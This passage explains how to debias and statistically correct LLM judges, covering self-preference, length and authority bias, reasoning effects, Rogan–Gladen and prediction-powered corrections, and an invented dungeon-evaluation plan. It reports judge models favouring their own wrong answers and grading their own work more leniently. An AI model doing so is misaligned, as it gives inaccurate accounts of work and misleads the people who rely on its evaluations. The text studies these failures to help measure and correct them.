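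RULERS had an advantage in this comparison because the other methods didn't get the 200 human-scored examples. The researchers report that in further tests, score adjustment wasn't the only cause of the gains. Matching the distributions can't change the order of the texts, except by creating ties, so it helps more with pass marks than with choosing the best draft, much like the training on player ratings described earlier. RULERS also can't repair a poor checklist, which would produce the same mistake on every text.

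Correcting for one feature, such as length, can make scores worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that length correlated at 0.79 with human scores on one set of summaries, so removing its influence also removed useful information. On another task, with seven answers to each prompt, the method recovered 58% of the top-two answers without a length correction and 52% with one. The correction helps only if people don't share the judge's preference for length, and checking this requires human ratings.

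### Prompts that target a bias

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% by having judges compare answers on one criterion at a time, which requires only a new prompt. If LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased judge in the results described earlier, improved by that average, its self-preference would fall from about 31 points to 21. The test used pairs of answers of about equal quality, so it can't show whether the judges also became more accurate.

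In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a judge checks its first verdict for a named bias and then judges again. This raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy from 76% to 92% on a test of bias toward long answers. On a test of bias toward authority, naming the bias in the original prompt raised the same model's accuracy from 51% to 75% without a second judgment. Both biases are easy to describe to a judge, but a judge's preference for its own style may be harder to correct because the judge would first have to detect that style.

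### Reasoning before the verdict

Two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's correct one, and found that reasoning made this less common. Roytburg and colleagues measured how much more likely a judge was to choose its own wrong answer than other models' wrong answers, and found limited evidence that reasoning reduced this difference.

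Both findings could be right. Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answers 60% of the time and other models' wrong answers 50% of the time, and reasoning lowers these rates to 30% and 20%. The judge now makes fewer mistakes, and chooses its own wrong answers half as often, but it still favors itself by 10 points.

The table gives unweighted averages for the five judges that both studies tested with and without step-by-step reasoning:

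| Task | Own wrong answers chosen, Chen | Own wrong answers chosen, Roytburg | Excess over others' wrong answers, Roytburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% → 29% | 38% → 37% | 2.1 → 8.5 points |
| General knowledge | 66% → 54% | 56% → 60% | 12.8 → 2.7 points |

The first two columns may differ partly because the studies treat inconsistent verdicts differently. Chen and colleagues counted a tie when the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 0% on their measure. Roytburg and colleagues averaged the two orders, which would give the same judge 50%. If reasoning made judges less consistent, the score on Chen and colleagues' measure could fall without any improvement in the judges' judgment.

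Roytburg and colleagues report that self-preference on general knowledge rose with reasoning. The raw votes fit this, but judges' preference for their own wrong answers, measured relative to their preference for other models' wrong answers, fell for all five judges. In mathematics, this relative preference rose for three of the five. These comparisons are rough because the general-knowledge results cover 58 to 145 wrong answers per judge without reasoning and 591 to 887 with it.

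Chen and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length. These models chose their own wrong answers even less often, 22% of the time in mathematics and 49% in general knowledge. But they were different models from the other judges, so the longer reasoning may not explain the whole drop.

Reasoning replaces a one-token verdict with a much longer reply, so it takes more compute. The extra compute is often worthwhile because reducing wrong verdicts is useful no matter who wrote the work, but reasoning doesn't reliably remove self-preference.

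### Correcting a pass rate

If people or a trusted program check some of the artefacts, their verdicts can be used to correct the judge's overall pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Sensitivity is the share of good artefacts that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it rejects. The judge's passes include both good and bad artefacts:

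observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example of 100 levels, the judge passed 95% of the levels, with a sensitivity of 0.975 and a specificity of 0.15:

true rate = (0.95 + 0.15 − 1) / (0.975 + 0.15 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.125 = 0.80

This is the correct answer, but it is exact only because the error rates come from the same 100 levels. On new levels, every rate in the formula is uncertain. Dividing by 0.125 multiplies errors by eight, so an observed rate that is one percentage point too high makes the corrected rate eight points too high.

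If the judge passes 950 of 1,000 new levels, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 100% for the true rate. The 100 checked levels alone give about 71% to 87%, so the estimate would be more precise without the judge's 1,000 new verdicts.

The correction works much better with a good judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviewers were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. This gave a denominator of 0.84, so the correction multiplied errors by only about 1.2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

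*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a system handling transactions. The paper concludes that when such a judge reports no failures, the result gives no information about the true failure rate without independent human checks.

The error rates must also apply to the levels being scored. A judge that is lenient toward its own work has lower specificity for its own levels than for another model's, so each generator needs its own checked sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that prediction-powered inference, a related correction method, fails when the items to check aren't chosen at random, so checking only the levels that look suspicious could bias the result.

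### How many human checks can a judge save?

Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's pass rate on unchecked artefacts, then adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a random checked sample. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much such methods can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's pass/fail verdicts and the correct ones, then even with unlimited verdicts, each human check is worth at most:

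1 / (1 − ρ²) human checks without a judge

Their main result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human checks needed.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 90 of 100 levels are good and the judge is right about 90 of them overall. In the best case, it rejects all 10 bad levels and mistakenly rejects 10 good ones, so only half of its rejections are correct. The correlation is 0.67, which makes each human check with the judge's help as informative as 1.8 checks without it, so 56 checks can replace 100. For the judge in the earlier 100-level example, the correlation is only 0.23, and each check is as informative as 1.06 without the judge.

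This limit doesn't necessarily apply when a model judges its own work, because checking can be easier than creating. A model may judge levels correctly more often than it writes good ones. But in Dorner and colleagues' experiments, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker models.

Without correction, a weaker judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has two options per question and uses the judge's own answers as the answer key. If several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong, each extra correct answer counts as an error, so the best model gets the lowest score.

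### An evaluation plan for a level generator

Suppose a studio wants to know how often model A writes dungeons that are playable and suit their stories, and whether A can help evaluate them. Model B is included for comparison. All the results below are invented.

1. Write the rubric, the pass mark and the planned analysis before generating anything. Then have each model write a dungeon for each of the same 1,000 stories.

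2. Run a search program that tracks both the player's position and the key, after testing it on a few handmade levels, including broken ones. It rejects 200 of A's dungeons, so 80% are playable. This figure doesn't depend on a judge.

3. Use the rejected dungeons to test A for self-preference. Without naming the authors, ask A whether each of 200 broken dungeons by A and 200 by B can be completed, and mix in playable ones by both. If the true false-pass rates were 20% and 10%, samples of this size would reveal a significant difference about four times in five. Matching the dungeons by type of flaw would make the comparison fairer.

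4. Test A and at least one unrelated model as judges of story fit, using 100 pairs in which one dungeon clearly suits its story better. Drop any judge that chooses correctly less than 80% of the time, the threshold Yang and colleagues used for answers. Have the remaining judges reason first and then pass or fail each of A's 800 playable dungeons. They should cite the tiles that support each verdict, so that a program can check that those tiles exist.

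5. Draw 100 of the 800 dungeons at random and have three people play each one. Use the majority's verdict on story fit as the gold label. These are the results for A as judge:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 63 | 6 |
| A fails | 7 | 24 |

6. Combine the human and model verdicts. The human checks alone give a pass rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. A passes 72% of the other 700 dungeons. The refined version of prediction-powered inference gives an estimate of about 72%, with a margin of about 7 points. A's 700 verdicts are therefore worth about 73 more human-checked dungeons. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give 74%, with a margin of about 10 points, so it makes more sense when the checked dungeons come from a different batch.

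7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for B's dungeons, with a separate human-checked sample, since A may be stricter with B's work than with its own.

8. If the scores will guide revisions, have people check a new random sample of the revised dungeons. Revision can remove the faults that the judge notices and leave the ones it misses, so the old error rates may no longer apply. A new judge, prompt or generator also calls for a new sample.
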